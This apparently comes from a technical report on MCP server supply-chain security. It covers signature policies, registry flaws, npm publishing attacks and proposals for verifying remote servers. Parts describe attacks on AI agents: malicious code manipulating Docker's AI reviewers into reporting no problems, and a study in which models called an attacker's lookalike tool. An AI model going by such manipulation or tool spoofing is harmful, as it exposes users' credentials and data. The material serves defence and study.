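The ".*" in this pattern matches any text, so the pattern accepts any workflow in any GitHub repository. Suppose an attacker has stolen the password for uploading the file-search image. The attacker builds a malicious version in a new repository, "someone-else/file-search-mcp", signs it with a workflow there, and uploads it under the official name. The signature, certificate and log entry are all genuine, so the loose policy accepts the image. The sound policy rejects it because the certificate names the wrong repository.

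Kyverno is a tool that enforces such policies, and its reference page, *ImageValidatingPolicy*, includes a sample pattern that is just as loose. The pattern appears beside an exact identity to show the syntax, but an administrator in a hurry could easily copy it.

Patterns can also be too strict. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* gives a sample pattern for accepting one company's workflows, in which "*" is meant to match anything. The field takes regular expressions, where "*" means "repeat the previous character", so the sample would reject the company's ordinary builds. Somebody will soon notice that mistake because the containers won't start, whereas a pattern that accepts too much never produces an error message.

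Even the sound policy doesn't protect against an attacker who gets malicious code onto the main branch or hijacks the release workflow, because the resulting certificate will contain the expected identity.

### Refusing to start an image

An administrator can enforce a policy on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers together, by using an admission controller. This program checks each request to start a container and can refuse it. In a demonstration by Kyverno, the cluster refused a test image signed with a different key from the one the policy required.

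The controller also has to make sure that the cluster runs the image it checked. If it verifies the image tagged "latest" and someone then moves the tag, the cluster could download a different image. SUSE, which makes its own admission controller, warns policy authors to start the container from the verified digest. Sigstore's controller and Kyverno can both replace a tag with a digest automatically.

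The default settings can let some images run unchecked. Sigstore's controller checks images only in the parts of a cluster that have opted in, and there it rejects any image that no policy mentions. Sidero Labs chose the opposite default for Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes machines, so an image that matches no rule can start unless the administrator adds a final rule to deny it. An administrator who moves between the two could easily assume the wrong default.

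If a policy in Sigstore's controller lists two accepted signers, a signature from either is enough. An administrator who adds the security team's key to the developer's policy, hoping to require both signatures, therefore makes the policy weaker. To require both, the administrator can write two separate policies, because an image must satisfy every policy that matches it, or add a rule requiring both signatures to the single policy.

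Admission control doesn't cover a server that an AI application starts on someone's laptop, so the program that launches the server has to check the image. In *OCI Images as MCP Packaging*, Osorio gives admission control as a reason to distribute MCP servers as images, and lists no equivalent for npm and PyPI packages. Osorio works for Stacklok, which sells tools for running MCP servers in containers, but the difference is real for companies that run their servers on a cluster.

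### What three distribution systems check

An MCP server's listing means something different depending on whether users find it through Docker's MCP Catalog, Stacklok's tools ToolHive and Dockyard, or the official MCP Registry and the marketplaces that copy its entries.

| Source of the server | Who signs the image | Checks before listing | Checks before starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's catalog, built by Docker | Docker, with a fixed key | Review of a pinned source commit | Signature check is a gateway option |
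| Docker's catalog, built by the publisher | The publisher, if anyone | Review of the submission | No Docker signature to check |
| ToolHive's built-in registry | Usually the publisher's build workflow | Review by maintainers | Signature and provenance, but a failure only causes a warning by default |
| Dockyard | Stacklok's build workflow, keyless | Scans of the running server and the image | Left to the user |
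| Official MCP Registry | No signature required | Control of the name and, for packages, a matching label | None |

Docker's MCP Catalog contains more than 300 servers, some of them remote. Since late 2025, Docker has tied every server it builds to an exact source commit (Docker, 2025). A nightly job looks for newer commits and proposes updates, which two AI coding tools review for malicious or risky behaviour. Critical findings block an update, but high-severity ones only produce a warning. When Docker announced this, staff still read the reports, but it planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the system.

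Malicious code could contain text that manipulates the AI reviewers. Docker therefore runs them without secrets, direct internet access or the ability to change the code. A manipulated reviewer could still report that it found no problems. Docker had found no malicious servers by December 2025, only programming errors that affected security, so the review hadn't yet faced a known attack. The commit pin also doesn't cover packages that the build downloads.

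Docker's documentation is inconsistent about who builds the images. The catalog's main page says that Docker builds and signs all local servers, but a copy of Docker's submission guide says that publishers can also supply a finished image. Publisher-supplied images run in isolated containers like the others but don't get Docker's signature or provenance. A user who needs a signature should therefore check the individual image.

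For images that Docker does build, the published example fetches Docker's public key from a file on the main branch of a GitHub repository. Anyone who can change that file can change which signatures pass, so it would be safer to save the key once and investigate if it changes. Docker's gateway, the program that starts the servers, can also check signatures. Docker lists this as an option but doesn't state whether it is on by default, so a user who wants the check should turn it on explicitly.

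**ToolHive** checks an image's signature against the signer that its registry expects. In Stacklok's *From unknown to verified*, the registry entry for GitHub's MCP server names the official repository, one workflow file and GitHub's token service as issuer. This is close to the sound policy above, but it names no branch. Unlike Docker's signature, this one comes from the server's publisher, so the user doesn't have to trust that a catalogue copied the right code.

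Stacklok's *thv run* has three modes for verifying images. The default is the weak point, because ToolHive prints a warning when an image fails verification but still starts the server. Stacklok recommends the strict mode for production. The lenient default makes sense while many servers are unsigned, but it lets a tampered image run if nobody reads the warning.

**Dockyard** builds container images for servers that exist only as npm, PyPI or Go packages. It starts each server with fake credentials and scans its tool descriptions for signs of prompt injection. A separate scanner looks for known flaws in the image. According to Stacklok's *Inside Dockyard*, Dockyard then signs the image and attaches a signed record of the MCP scan, which an admission controller can require. Dockyard had about 45 servers in May 2026.

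Dockyard's signature shows that Stacklok packaged and scanned the server, but it doesn't prove that the author's package was genuine. Dockyard looks for provenance from the original author, but missing or invalid provenance only produces a warning. The sample configuration for one server requests version 2.2.0 of the package but names the source code of version 1.0.17. The line may just be outdated, but a strict check would catch this kind of mismatch. The scans also have limits, since a scan of tool descriptions would probably have missed the hidden copy in postmark-mcp, which was in the code.

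Stacklok's suggested command for verifying a Dockyard image is looser than necessary, because it accepts the build workflow from any branch. Someone who could create a branch but not change the main one might be able to edit the workflow on their own branch and get a signature that passes. The command also identifies the image by its version tag. Stacklok's *Verify the distribution*, written for its commercial product, has a better procedure that looks up the image's digest first and verifies the digest.

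**The official MCP Registry** checks that publishers control the names they use. To publish under "io.github.ana", a developer has to log in to GitHub as ana or publish from a workflow in one of ana's repositories. For names based on a company's domain, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry* (2025) requires proof of control through the domain's DNS records or website. If an entry points to a container image, the image must also have a label with the server's name. Only someone who can build and upload the image can add that label, so a match shows that the image's owner agreed to the listing.

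Nobody at the registry reviews the code. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* leaves security scanning to the package registries and to marketplaces that reuse the entries. The maintainers remove malicious servers after someone reports them, as Model Context Protocol (2025) explained at the launch. The developer of postmark-mcp could have passed the name and package checks by publishing under their own GitHub name, and users would have had to notice that the name wasn't Postmark's.

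### The check that passed when it couldn't run

In May 2026 the MCP Registry's maintainers disclosed a flaw in the label check, CVE-2026-45781. To read an image's label, the registry contacted the service that stored the image, often Docker Hub. Docker Hub allows 100 anonymous requests every six hours from one internet address and returns an error for any more. When the registry received that error, it skipped the check and accepted the entry.

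The developers did this deliberately to put user experience ahead of strict validation during heavy traffic, according to a code comment quoted in the advisory that Corgea's *MCP Registry* reproduces. For npm, PyPI and the other package types, the registry rejected the entry if it couldn't complete the check.

An attacker could cause the error on purpose by submitting about 100 entries that were bound to fail, which would use up the registry's allowance in roughly 33 seconds. The attacker could then claim any public image on Docker Hub in the next entry. Ryan Vonbrubeck, who reported the flaw, demonstrated this on a local copy of the registry's code but didn't test the live registry. The local copy rejected an entry when a simulated image service reported that the image didn't exist, but accepted it when the service reported too many requests.

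The attack let attackers attach a reputable company's image to entries under their own names, and so benefit from the company's reputation. It didn't change the image or let them publish under anyone else's name. Vonbrubeck rated the severity medium, and the maintainers settled on low, 3.5 out of 10, which seems fair for the direct harm. But entries can also contain launch instructions, such as command-line arguments, and the advisory doesn't discuss what an attacker could do by starting a genuine image with harmful instructions.

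NIST's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026) lists the flaw as fixed in version 1.7.9 and classes it as "failing open", meaning that a security check lets things through when it breaks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) notes that ordinary traffic could trigger it too, so the registry may have accepted some honest entries without checking them. Updating the software doesn't recheck those entries. The old code logged each skipped check, so the maintainers would have a list to work from if they kept the logs.

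Attackers have a reason to break a check that fails open, so software should treat "could not check" as a separate result from "passed". The registry could have asked the publisher to try again later, or held the entry back until Docker Hub answered, as Vonbrubeck suggested. Logging in to Docker Hub would also have doubled the registry's allowance and kept it separate from anonymous traffic.

An admission controller that fails closed refuses images whenever it can't check them, so a company may be unable to restart its own servers during an outage that cuts off the verification service. People also turn off checks that get in their way. When Docker retired its older signing system, Docker Content Trust, anyone who left it on after 8 August 2025 faced failed downloads of Docker's official images. Cloudsmith, which sells package hosting, told users to turn it off and move to Cosign, but those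 who turned it off without moving to Cosign were left with no signature check.

For an MCP server with important credentials, failing closed is still the better choice, provided someone has tested what happens during an outage. A delay in publishing a registry entry does even less harm, since the servers already running aren't affected.

### How many servers are signed?

There seems to be no published count of signed MCP servers, or of users who check the signatures. The closest figures are for software in general. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021, though one project can account for thousands of them by signing each build.

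Catalogue sizes suggest that signed MCP images are a small minority. Docker's catalog and Dockyard together list fewer than 400 servers by the rough figures above, while Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from public registries. The comparison is crude because the registry entries include duplicates and abandoned projects, and some publishers outside both catalogues also sign their images.

Researchers could count signatures fairly easily, since anyone can look them up for a public image. Counting the users who verify them is much harder, because the check happens on the user's own machine and need not leave a public trace. That would take a survey or usage data from tools such as ToolHive.

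## Why has malware carried valid provenance?

Malware can carry a true provenance record if an attacker hijacks a package's genuine build, or adds malicious code to its repository and lets the build run normally. Attackers did both on npm in 2026, and one of the packages they compromised was an MCP server. They published the malware through trusted publishing, which was supposed to make stolen credentials less useful.

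### Publishing without a stored token

A build workflow that published to npm used to need a stored token. npm's "classic" tokens gave broad access and could last indefinitely, so anyone who stole one could publish a malicious version of a package without making its source code public. npm revoked all classic tokens in December 2025, according to The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026). It did so after Sha1-Hulud, a worm that stole developers' tokens and used them to infect their packages.

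Trusted publishing replaces the stored token. In the package's npm settings, the maintainer names one GitHub repository and one workflow file. Each time that workflow runs, it gets an identity token from GitHub and exchanges it with npm for a publishing credential that lasts only minutes. npm has offered trusted publishing to everyone since July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). GitHub, which owns npm, says removing long-lived credentials from build systems is the most useful thing developers can do against these attacks.

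This is good advice, but it makes the workflow the target, because anyone who can change the workflow, or run code inside it, may be able to publish. The TanStack attack in May 2026 showed that The Hacker News had been too optimistic in February, when it predicted that universal use of trusted publishing "would almost completely erase" the problem of supply-chain attacks.

Missing provenance still exposes many attackers who publish from outside the workflow. In June 2026 someone took over the npm packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, and added a malicious dependency to 143 of them. Mastra's genuine releases used trusted publishing and had provenance, but SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* found that the malicious ones had none. An installer that required provenance would have rejected them.

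Trusted publishing itself also had a flaw. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified a trusted repository only by its name, although GitHub's identity tokens also contain a permanent number for each repository. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could often claim the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish the package. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. It is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

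On 2 October 2026, GitHub announced a fix under which a package's first successful release ties its configuration to the repository's permanent identity. It is unclear from GitHub's statement whether this covers older configurations. Help Net Security advises users to check that the provenance names the repository they expect. This works if the project has moved and the user knows its new name, but it fails if the user still expects the old name, because that name appears in the attacker's provenance.

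### TanStack: a hijacked build

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, without stealing an npm token or changing the code on the project's main branch. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the postmortem that TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote the same day.

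The attack began with a workflow that measured how proposed changes affected the size of the libraries. It used `pull_request_target`, the same trigger attackers had exploited at Trivy. The attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build", and the workflow built the attacker's code immediately. TanStack's ordinary test workflow never ran, because no maintainer gave the approval it needed for the pull request.

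The size-measuring workflow's author had seen the danger of running outside code and limited the job that ran it to read-only permissions. But those permissions didn't stop the job from writing to the build cache, because GitHub used a separate internal token to save it. TanStack's release workflow used the same cache.

The release workflow looked up its cached packages under a name based on a hash of the project's public lock file. Unit 42 explains that the attacker could therefore work out the name in advance. The attacker's code saved a 1.1 GB cache entry under that name, with malicious files among the packages. Two minutes later the attacker removed every change from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch, but the poisoned cache entry remained.

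Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow had permission to request identity tokens, as trusted publishing requires. It restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's program, which searched the memory of the GitHub process running the build, found the identity token and used it to publish directly to npm.

The project's tests then failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the first malicious packages were already on npm. The maintainers had merged another change in the meantime, and the release run for that change published a second malicious version of each package.

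The program also used the token to sign through Sigstore, according to SLSA. Each package therefore had an attestation that correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. A user who checked all three against the expected values would have accepted the malware.

Unit 42 partly blames TanStack's trusted-publishing settings, saying they trusted the whole repository instead of one workflow on a protected branch. According to TanStack's postmortem, however, the settings named the release workflow on the main branch. If the postmortem is right, stricter settings would have made no difference, because the stolen token came from that workflow.

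Limiting which part of the workflow could request a token would probably have helped more. TanStack could have put publishing in a separate job that started only after the tests passed, and let only that job request a token. The malware would then have found no token in the job that ran the tests, but it could still have altered the files that the publishing job uploaded.

The TanStack attack, which InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes as sophisticated, used parts that were already public. A researcher had described this kind of cache poisoning in 2024, and the attacker copied the memory-reading script from a March 2025 attack, including the comment that credited its author.

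The malicious packages listed an extra dependency that appeared to come from TanStack's own repository, but the code was in the attacker's fork, a personal copy of the repository that anyone can make. OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) explains that GitHub makes commits from forks available under the original repository's address. Someone reading a package's dependency list could easily have mistaken the dependency for official code.

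During installation, the malware collected cloud, GitHub and npm credentials and tried to infect other packages that the victim maintained. It belonged to a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which Unit 42 attributes to TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack in March. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had found 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including the official TypeScript client of the AI company Mistral. One victim, the monitoring company Grafana Labs, found that the attack had affected its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems (*Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, 2026).

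Unit 42 also estimates that there were 520 million downloads in the affected window. The number of malicious downloads was almost certainly lower, since react-router, one of the affected TanStack packages, gets only about 12.7 million downloads a week. TanStack didn't know how many malicious downloads there had been when it published its postmortem.

### dforge-mcp: altered source code

On 9 September 2026, an attacker used the account of the maintainer of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, an MCP server on npm, for 105 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine reports this from an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker could push changes directly to the main branch. They first edited three lines so that any push there would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone's involvement.

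The first malicious release, 0.2.20, failed and made the package impossible to install. The next, 0.2.21, worked and was the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. It contained a loader (a small program that fetches further malware) that CloudSEK named GHAPPIER. The loader was a single line in a 99 KB file, and it eventually gave the attacker a remote shell on the victim's machine.

The loader ran when the MCP server started, so blocking npm's installation scripts would not have helped. Someone who installed version 0.2.21 but never started the server was safe. This is less reassuring for an MCP server than for most packages, because an AI application may start it automatically.

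GitHub Actions built the attacker's commit, npm accepted the workflow's identity token, and the provenance correctly recorded the commit. The attacker didn't need to interfere with the build, and CloudSEK found no sign that they had exploited a flaw in GitHub, npm or any package.

A stored npm token would not necessarily have prevented this, since someone who can rewrite the workflow can usually make it use the token. In some other ecosystems, access to the repository has always been enough to publish a package. OpenSourceMalware points out that a developer publishes a Go module by pushing a tag to its repository, without a separate publishing credential.

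CloudSEK couldn't establish how the attacker got the account, but suspects that a malicious extension or package had infected a developer's computer. Code in another victim's repository matched PolinRider, a credential-stealing campaign that other researchers attribute to North Korea, but CloudSEK's own check didn't confirm that attribution. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attackers had compromised any organisation. Still, anyone whose launcher fetched the newest version during those 35 minutes could have been infected.

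### Red Hat and AsyncAPI

On 1 June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages under the name @redhat-cloud-services. According to Unit 42, the attacker avoided code review by pushing "orphan" commits, which have no connection to a project's earlier history. The attacker then started workflows that built and published the packages with valid provenance. As in the dforge-mcp case, the attacker had altered the source code.

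The AsyncAPI attack of 14 July is harder to classify. AsyncAPI is a standard for describing how programs exchange messages. An attacker published five malicious versions of four AsyncAPI npm packages in about 80 minutes. The packages had more than 3 million weekly downloads in total, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026). That morning, the attacker had sent AsyncAPI a malicious pull request, and a workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger had processed it, much as happened at TanStack.

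Microsoft (2026) gives two versions of what happened next. Its overview says the workflow exposed the access token of asyncapi-bot, an account the project used for automated tasks. According to its more cautious detailed account, the logs show that the workflow processed the malicious commit and that someone later pushed commits as asyncapi-bot, but not how that person got the bot's credentials. Datadog Security Labs also thinks the attacker got them through a flaw in the build system, which is likely given the timing but unproven.

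In either case, AsyncAPI belongs with the altered-source attacks. The attacker pushed malicious code to the project's own repositories, and the genuine release workflows built it. The provenance correctly recorded the repositories, workflows and unauthorised commits. At TanStack, by contrast, the commits that started the release workflow were legitimate, and the malware came from the cache. StepSecurity (2026) concludes from the AsyncAPI attack that provenance doesn't protect a project whose push credentials have been stolen.

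### Did the TanStack packages reach Build level 3?

Unit 42 called TanStack the first known case in which a worm's npm packages carried valid Build level 3 provenance, and several other reports also said level 3. But the SLSA project says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2 and that the platform behind the TanStack packages did not meet the isolation rules for level 3.

The TanStack attacker poisoned the release workflow's cache and took the token that gave access to signing. The SLSA specification requires a level 3 build platform to prevent both.

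The mistake is easy to make because a provenance record identifies the builder but not its level. The TanStack records identified only an ordinary GitHub-hosted machine, not the kind of shared workflow that can reach level 3. The packages' valid signatures showed that nobody had altered the records after signing, which is a level 2 guarantee.

The packages met only level 2, so moving to level 3 is worthwhile for other projects. If they had really met level 3, a stricter build platform would offer little protection against another attack of this kind.

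SLSA's claim that level 3 would have prevented this attack is reasonable, because the attacker got into the release workflow only through the cache. But SLSA acknowledges that it doesn't assess whether a workflow's triggers are safe. A project on a level 3 platform could still run a stranger's code with access to the project's credentials, such as a bot's token. An attacker who stole that token could alter the source code, as someone probably did at AsyncAPI.

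### Which remedies would have worked?

| Remedy | Hijacked build: TanStack | Altered source: dforge-mcp, Red Hat, AsyncAPI |
|---|---|---|
| Build level 3 isolation | Would have blocked the poisoned cache | No help |
| Source track rules | No help, since the commits were honest | Level 4 could help if users or registries check it |
| Required review of code changes | No help, since nobody merged the malicious code | Could stop one stolen account that can't bypass review |
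| Independent rebuilding | Could reveal malware missing from the source | Would reproduce the malware |
| Approval of each release | Would have blocked direct publishing | Could stop an attacker who has only GitHub access |

**Isolation** keeps other builds from interfering, but it doesn't help if the source is malicious. The dforge-mcp loader was in the commit, so even a perfectly isolated build would have produced the same malware with the same true provenance.

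Even when the source code is clean, isolation doesn't protect a build from the packages it installs. A malicious npm dependency could have altered TanStack's releases on a level 3 platform too.

GitHub has since closed the path the TanStack attacker used. According to GitHub, workflows with untrusted triggers have had read-only access to the shared cache since June 2026. Its standard step for downloading code also no longer downloads code from forks in workflows with commonly exploited triggers, unless the project explicitly allows it. Either change would probably have stopped the attack. But a workflow can still request an identity token while running other code, so these changes alone don't bring npm's provenance to level 3.

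TanStack removed the dangerous trigger from its workflows. It also considered restricting pull requests, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. That would reduce the risk from strangers' code, but an open-source project would probably lose some of the outside contributions it depends on.

**Source track rules** help only if the attacker has to break one. Level 2 requires a record of changes, but in the AsyncAPI case that record would have listed asyncapi-bot, an account the project used. Source level 4 would have been an obstacle because it requires two trusted people to agree to each change. SLSA recommends checking source attestations together with build provenance, so that a package fails if its source broke the rules, even if its build was genuine. This protects npm users only if the project produces those attestations and npm or the users require them.

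**Required review** can stop an attacker with one stolen account, even if no user checks an attestation, provided the repository enforces it for everything a workflow can publish from. The Red Hat attacker avoided review by using orphan commits, and asyncapi-bot could push directly to branches that triggered automatic publishing. Projects often exempt bots from review so that releases don't wait for a person, which makes a bot's token especially valuable to an attacker.

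Workflow files need the same protection as the program's code. In the dforge-mcp attack, the edits to the release workflow were a clear warning sign, and a second maintainer might have questioned them. But many MCP servers probably have only one maintainer, which leaves nobody else to review such edits.

Review can also delay a fix. Someone demonstrated the weakness in AsyncAPI's workflow on 29 April. A fix proposed on 17 May was still waiting for review when the attack happened almost two months later. The workflow only produced previews of documentation, so the project could have switched it off until someone had time to review the fix.

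**Independent rebuilding** means someone else builds the package from the same source code on separate machines. A rebuild of TanStack's source would not have used the poisoned cache, so it would not have contained the 2.3 MB malicious file. SLSA describes two ways to use a rebuild. Users can install it instead of the original, or the rebuilder can compare the two and report any difference.

The comparison works best with reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces an identical file. Many builds include the current time or slightly different dependencies, so a mismatch may be harmless. Rebuilding also takes time. A check that finished an hour after release would have been too late for someone who installed one of the TanStack packages immediately. A cooldown would help by giving the rebuilder a few days to find a difference.

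An independent rebuild of dforge-mcp could have given false reassurance. The rebuilder would have used the attacker's commit and produced the same loader. Matching files from two independent builders would show only that the build had followed the source, but they would look like strong evidence that the package was safe. A malicious dependency could also end up in both builds if both builders downloaded it, and the files would still match.

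Since 22 May 2026, npm's staged publishing has let maintainers **approve each release** before it is published. Dr. Web's *npm zwingt zur 2FA* explains that a maintainer can set trusted publishing to "stage-only". npm then blocks direct publishing from a workflow and holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. GitHub describes this as optional, although the article's headline says that npm forces it on people.

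With this setting, TanStack's maintainers would have found 84 unexpected versions waiting for approval. But the malware had also broken the tests, which the postmortem describes as luck. A more careful attacker could have let the tests pass and added malware to the release the maintainers were expecting. The maintainers might well have approved it, since a second login factor verifies who is approving a release but doesn't show that anyone has examined it.

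Staged publishing would also have stopped the attackers at AsyncAPI and dforge-mcp if they had access only to GitHub. If CloudSEK is right that the dforge-mcp attacker had infected a developer's computer, the attacker might have tricked that developer into approving the release. This would be harder if approval required a physical security key instead of a typed code. Requiring a second maintainer to approve releases from a different computer would be better still.

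## What can a client verify about a remote server?

A client that connects to a remote MCP server can check the server's address, the TLS certificate for that address and the tools it offers, but none of these identifies the code the server is running. The company that deploys the server can check the server image's signature and provenance before starting it. The company's customers never receive the image, and even if the company published the image's digest, they couldn't tell whether the server was running that image.

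*TrustShiftProbe* (2026) points out that the AI application sees only the server's replies, not the server's memory or code. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, states that the protocol has no built-in way for a client to check whether a server has changed since the user approved it.

Outside researchers can't see much more than clients can. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 remote servers from two public registries and found that 82.9% of the reachable ones were closed to automated security analysis. This is partly a side effect of good security practice, since requiring a login blocks researchers as well as attackers.

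The client faces two dangers. An impostor may pass off their own server as the company's file-search server, or an attacker may break into the real server after the customer has approved it.

### What TLS proves

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When a client uses it to connect to files.example.com, the server presents a certificate in which a certificate authority ties that domain name to a public key. The server also proves that it holds the matching private key. These checks establish that the client has reached a machine entitled to use that name, and that nobody in between can read or alter the traffic.

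Checking the server's certificate stops an impostor who intercepts the connection, but not one who registers a similar name and gets a certificate for it. Metere (2026) notes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that even "evil.example" can have a valid certificate. OAuth doesn't show whether the user should trust the server, since it only determines whether the user may use it.

Many servers don't have their own domain. *Exposed by Design* lists hosting platforms that give customers subdomains of a shared domain, such as vercel.app. Anyone can open an account there and choose a plausible name, and the platform may use one certificate for all its customers.

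A client can learn little about who runs a server from its network address. In the sample of 179, 85.5% of the reachable servers were on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare runs some customers' programs itself but also relays traffic to machines elsewhere, so the address often doesn't show where the server is.

Since July 2026, servers have also stated their own identity in every result, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*. An impostor can simply copy this.

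### When a call reaches the wrong provider

A client can connect to every server at its correct address and still send a call to the wrong one. The model chooses from the merged tool list by name, description and input schema, and tools on different servers may share a name. If the user has also connected to an attacker's server, the model may choose a lookalike tool from that server instead of the intended one.

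Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, call this "provider misbinding". They connected five models to a genuine server, whose tool fetched and stored a dataset, and to an attacker's server with one tool. They tested 12 versions of the attacker's tool, running 50 trials of each version with every model. The table shows how often the model called the attacker's tool for six of the 12 versions. An "approved" description adds claims such as "officially verified" to the genuine description.

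| Attacker's tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, compatible inputs | 12% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 28% |
| Same name and description, compatible inputs | 100% | 6% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Same name, "approved" description, compatible inputs | 96% | 26% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
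| Unrelated name, "approved" description, compatible inputs | 4% | 0% | 42% | 20% | 50% |

When the attacker's tool copied the genuine tool's name and description and accepted the same inputs, no model ever chose the genuine one. Claude asked the user which tool to use in 94% of trials, and Gemini in 16%. Asking is much safer, but it helps only if the user can tell the two tools apart.

Half of the test requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but three models still chose the attacker's copy every time.

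The 100% rates are a little odd, because a model that saw no difference between two tools should pick the genuine one about half the time. The order of the tools may explain these rates, but the paper doesn't describe a test that varied it. The rates also depend on wording. When the last condition in the table was repeated with five unrelated names, GPT-5.4's rate averaged 25%, up from 4%. The tests covered only one task, and some of the models were more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in real use. They are still good evidence that a model's choice of tool doesn't verify who provides it.

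The remedy belongs in the client, where each tool can be traced to the connection it came from. Anbiaee and colleagues suggest signed tool lists and identifiers tied to the provider, with the client enforcing the match. In June 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* listed "Tool identity across servers" as an open topic with nobody assigned.

### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Metere's proposal began at Enclawed, which makes a security-hardened gateway for AI agents. The company wanted its agent to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving the model every tool on them, such as one that might delete a whole mailbox. The design combines a signed document about the server with a list of the tools the model may call.

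The server publishes the document at a fixed location on its own domain. One for the invented file-search server might look like this:

```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "file-search-mcp",
  "publisher": "example-org",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["files.example.com"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-org-2026",
  "signature": "..."
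}
```

"Clearance" is the most sensitive class of data the server may handle. The signature covers every field except itself. The server's operator can sign the document offline, but the client accepts the signature only if the client's operator has put the signing key on a list of trusted keys. That list also limits which clearance levels each key can be used to sign for, so a server can't raise its own clearance.

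Before it treats the connection as approved, the client makes these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The document is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and names a signing key.
3. The key is on the client's list.
4. The key hasn't expired.
5. The key may vouch for the stated clearance.
6. The signature matches the contents.
7. The clearance is high enough for the data involved.
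8. If the document lists hosts, the client is connected to one of them.

The last check matters because the document is public, so an impostor can copy it and serve it from another domain. The copy passes the first seven checks, and only the host list exposes it. Metere recommends the list but leaves it optional.

The client repeats the checks at every tool call and refuses any tool that isn't on its own list for that server. This would also limit provider misbinding, because the model couldn't call a tool on a server that nobody had approved.

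Google doesn't publish such a document. For Google's servers, Enclawed's software skips the document check and relies on a locally signed configuration that contains Google's address and the permitted tools. TLS and the tool list, rather than the new server signature, therefore protect the case that inspired the proposal. Enclawed also has a lenient mode, in which a failed check produces only a warning and the application can choose to continue.

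**Revocation** is the weakest part. A signing key can have an expiry date, but the document itself can't, and clients have no online way to learn that someone has stolen a key. Metere leaves both problems to future work. For now, each client's operator has to remove a stolen key by hand, probably with a restart, because the strict version locks its key list at startup. The operator can also delete the server's entry from the client's configuration, since the client can't call a server that has no entry.

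The evaluation tested whether the software follows its own rules. In the main tests, it accepted two valid documents, rejected 12 invalid ones and refused 31 disguised tool names. A language model then generated 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the software refused them all. These generated tests add less evidence than their number suggests, because the software accepts only exact tool names and the model had no trusted key to sign with, so any acceptance would have meant a programming error. The handwritten tests were more useful, since they revealed that an earlier version didn't check the host. None of the tests involved an approved server that had turned hostile, a case the proposal explicitly excludes.

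SEP-2809, the companion proposal to the MCP project, was still listed as a draft in the June charter and wasn't among the accepted or final proposals in the project's index in late November. Under the project's rules, a proposal needs a sponsor, usually a working group, and goes dormant after 180 days without one. It is unclear whether SEP-2809 has a sponsor. If it doesn't, it will go dormant by about 10 December 2026, although the author could revive it later.

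The draft also needs an update because its second way to deliver the document uses MCP's opening handshake, which the July version of the protocol removed, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

### Capability certificates

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) proposes that servers carry certificates listing what they may do, such as offer tools or supply data. Makers of AI applications, such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains, would issue the certificates and recognise each other's. A commercial server would prove control of its domain, and an open-source one would prove control of its npm or PyPI account. The paper doesn't report that any of these companies has agreed.

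This proposal has stricter revocation rules. Issuers would revoke a certificate within four hours in an emergency, and clients would get updated certificate status every hour. A client would also record that a server had a certificate and warn the user if the server later connected without one.

In tests with 847 attack scenarios, the full design cut the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. The design also labels each message with its origin and asks the user before data moves between servers, and the tests don't separate the effect of the certificates from the effect of these measures. The result also assumes that users read those requests carefully.

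### Hardware attestation

Of these ideas, only hardware attestation gives the client evidence about the server's code. The server runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the processor shields even from the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how it works. At launch, the processor computes a hash of the initial code and configuration, called the measurement. The client sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and the measurement. The client checks that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the random number is its own, and that the measurement is the one it expects.

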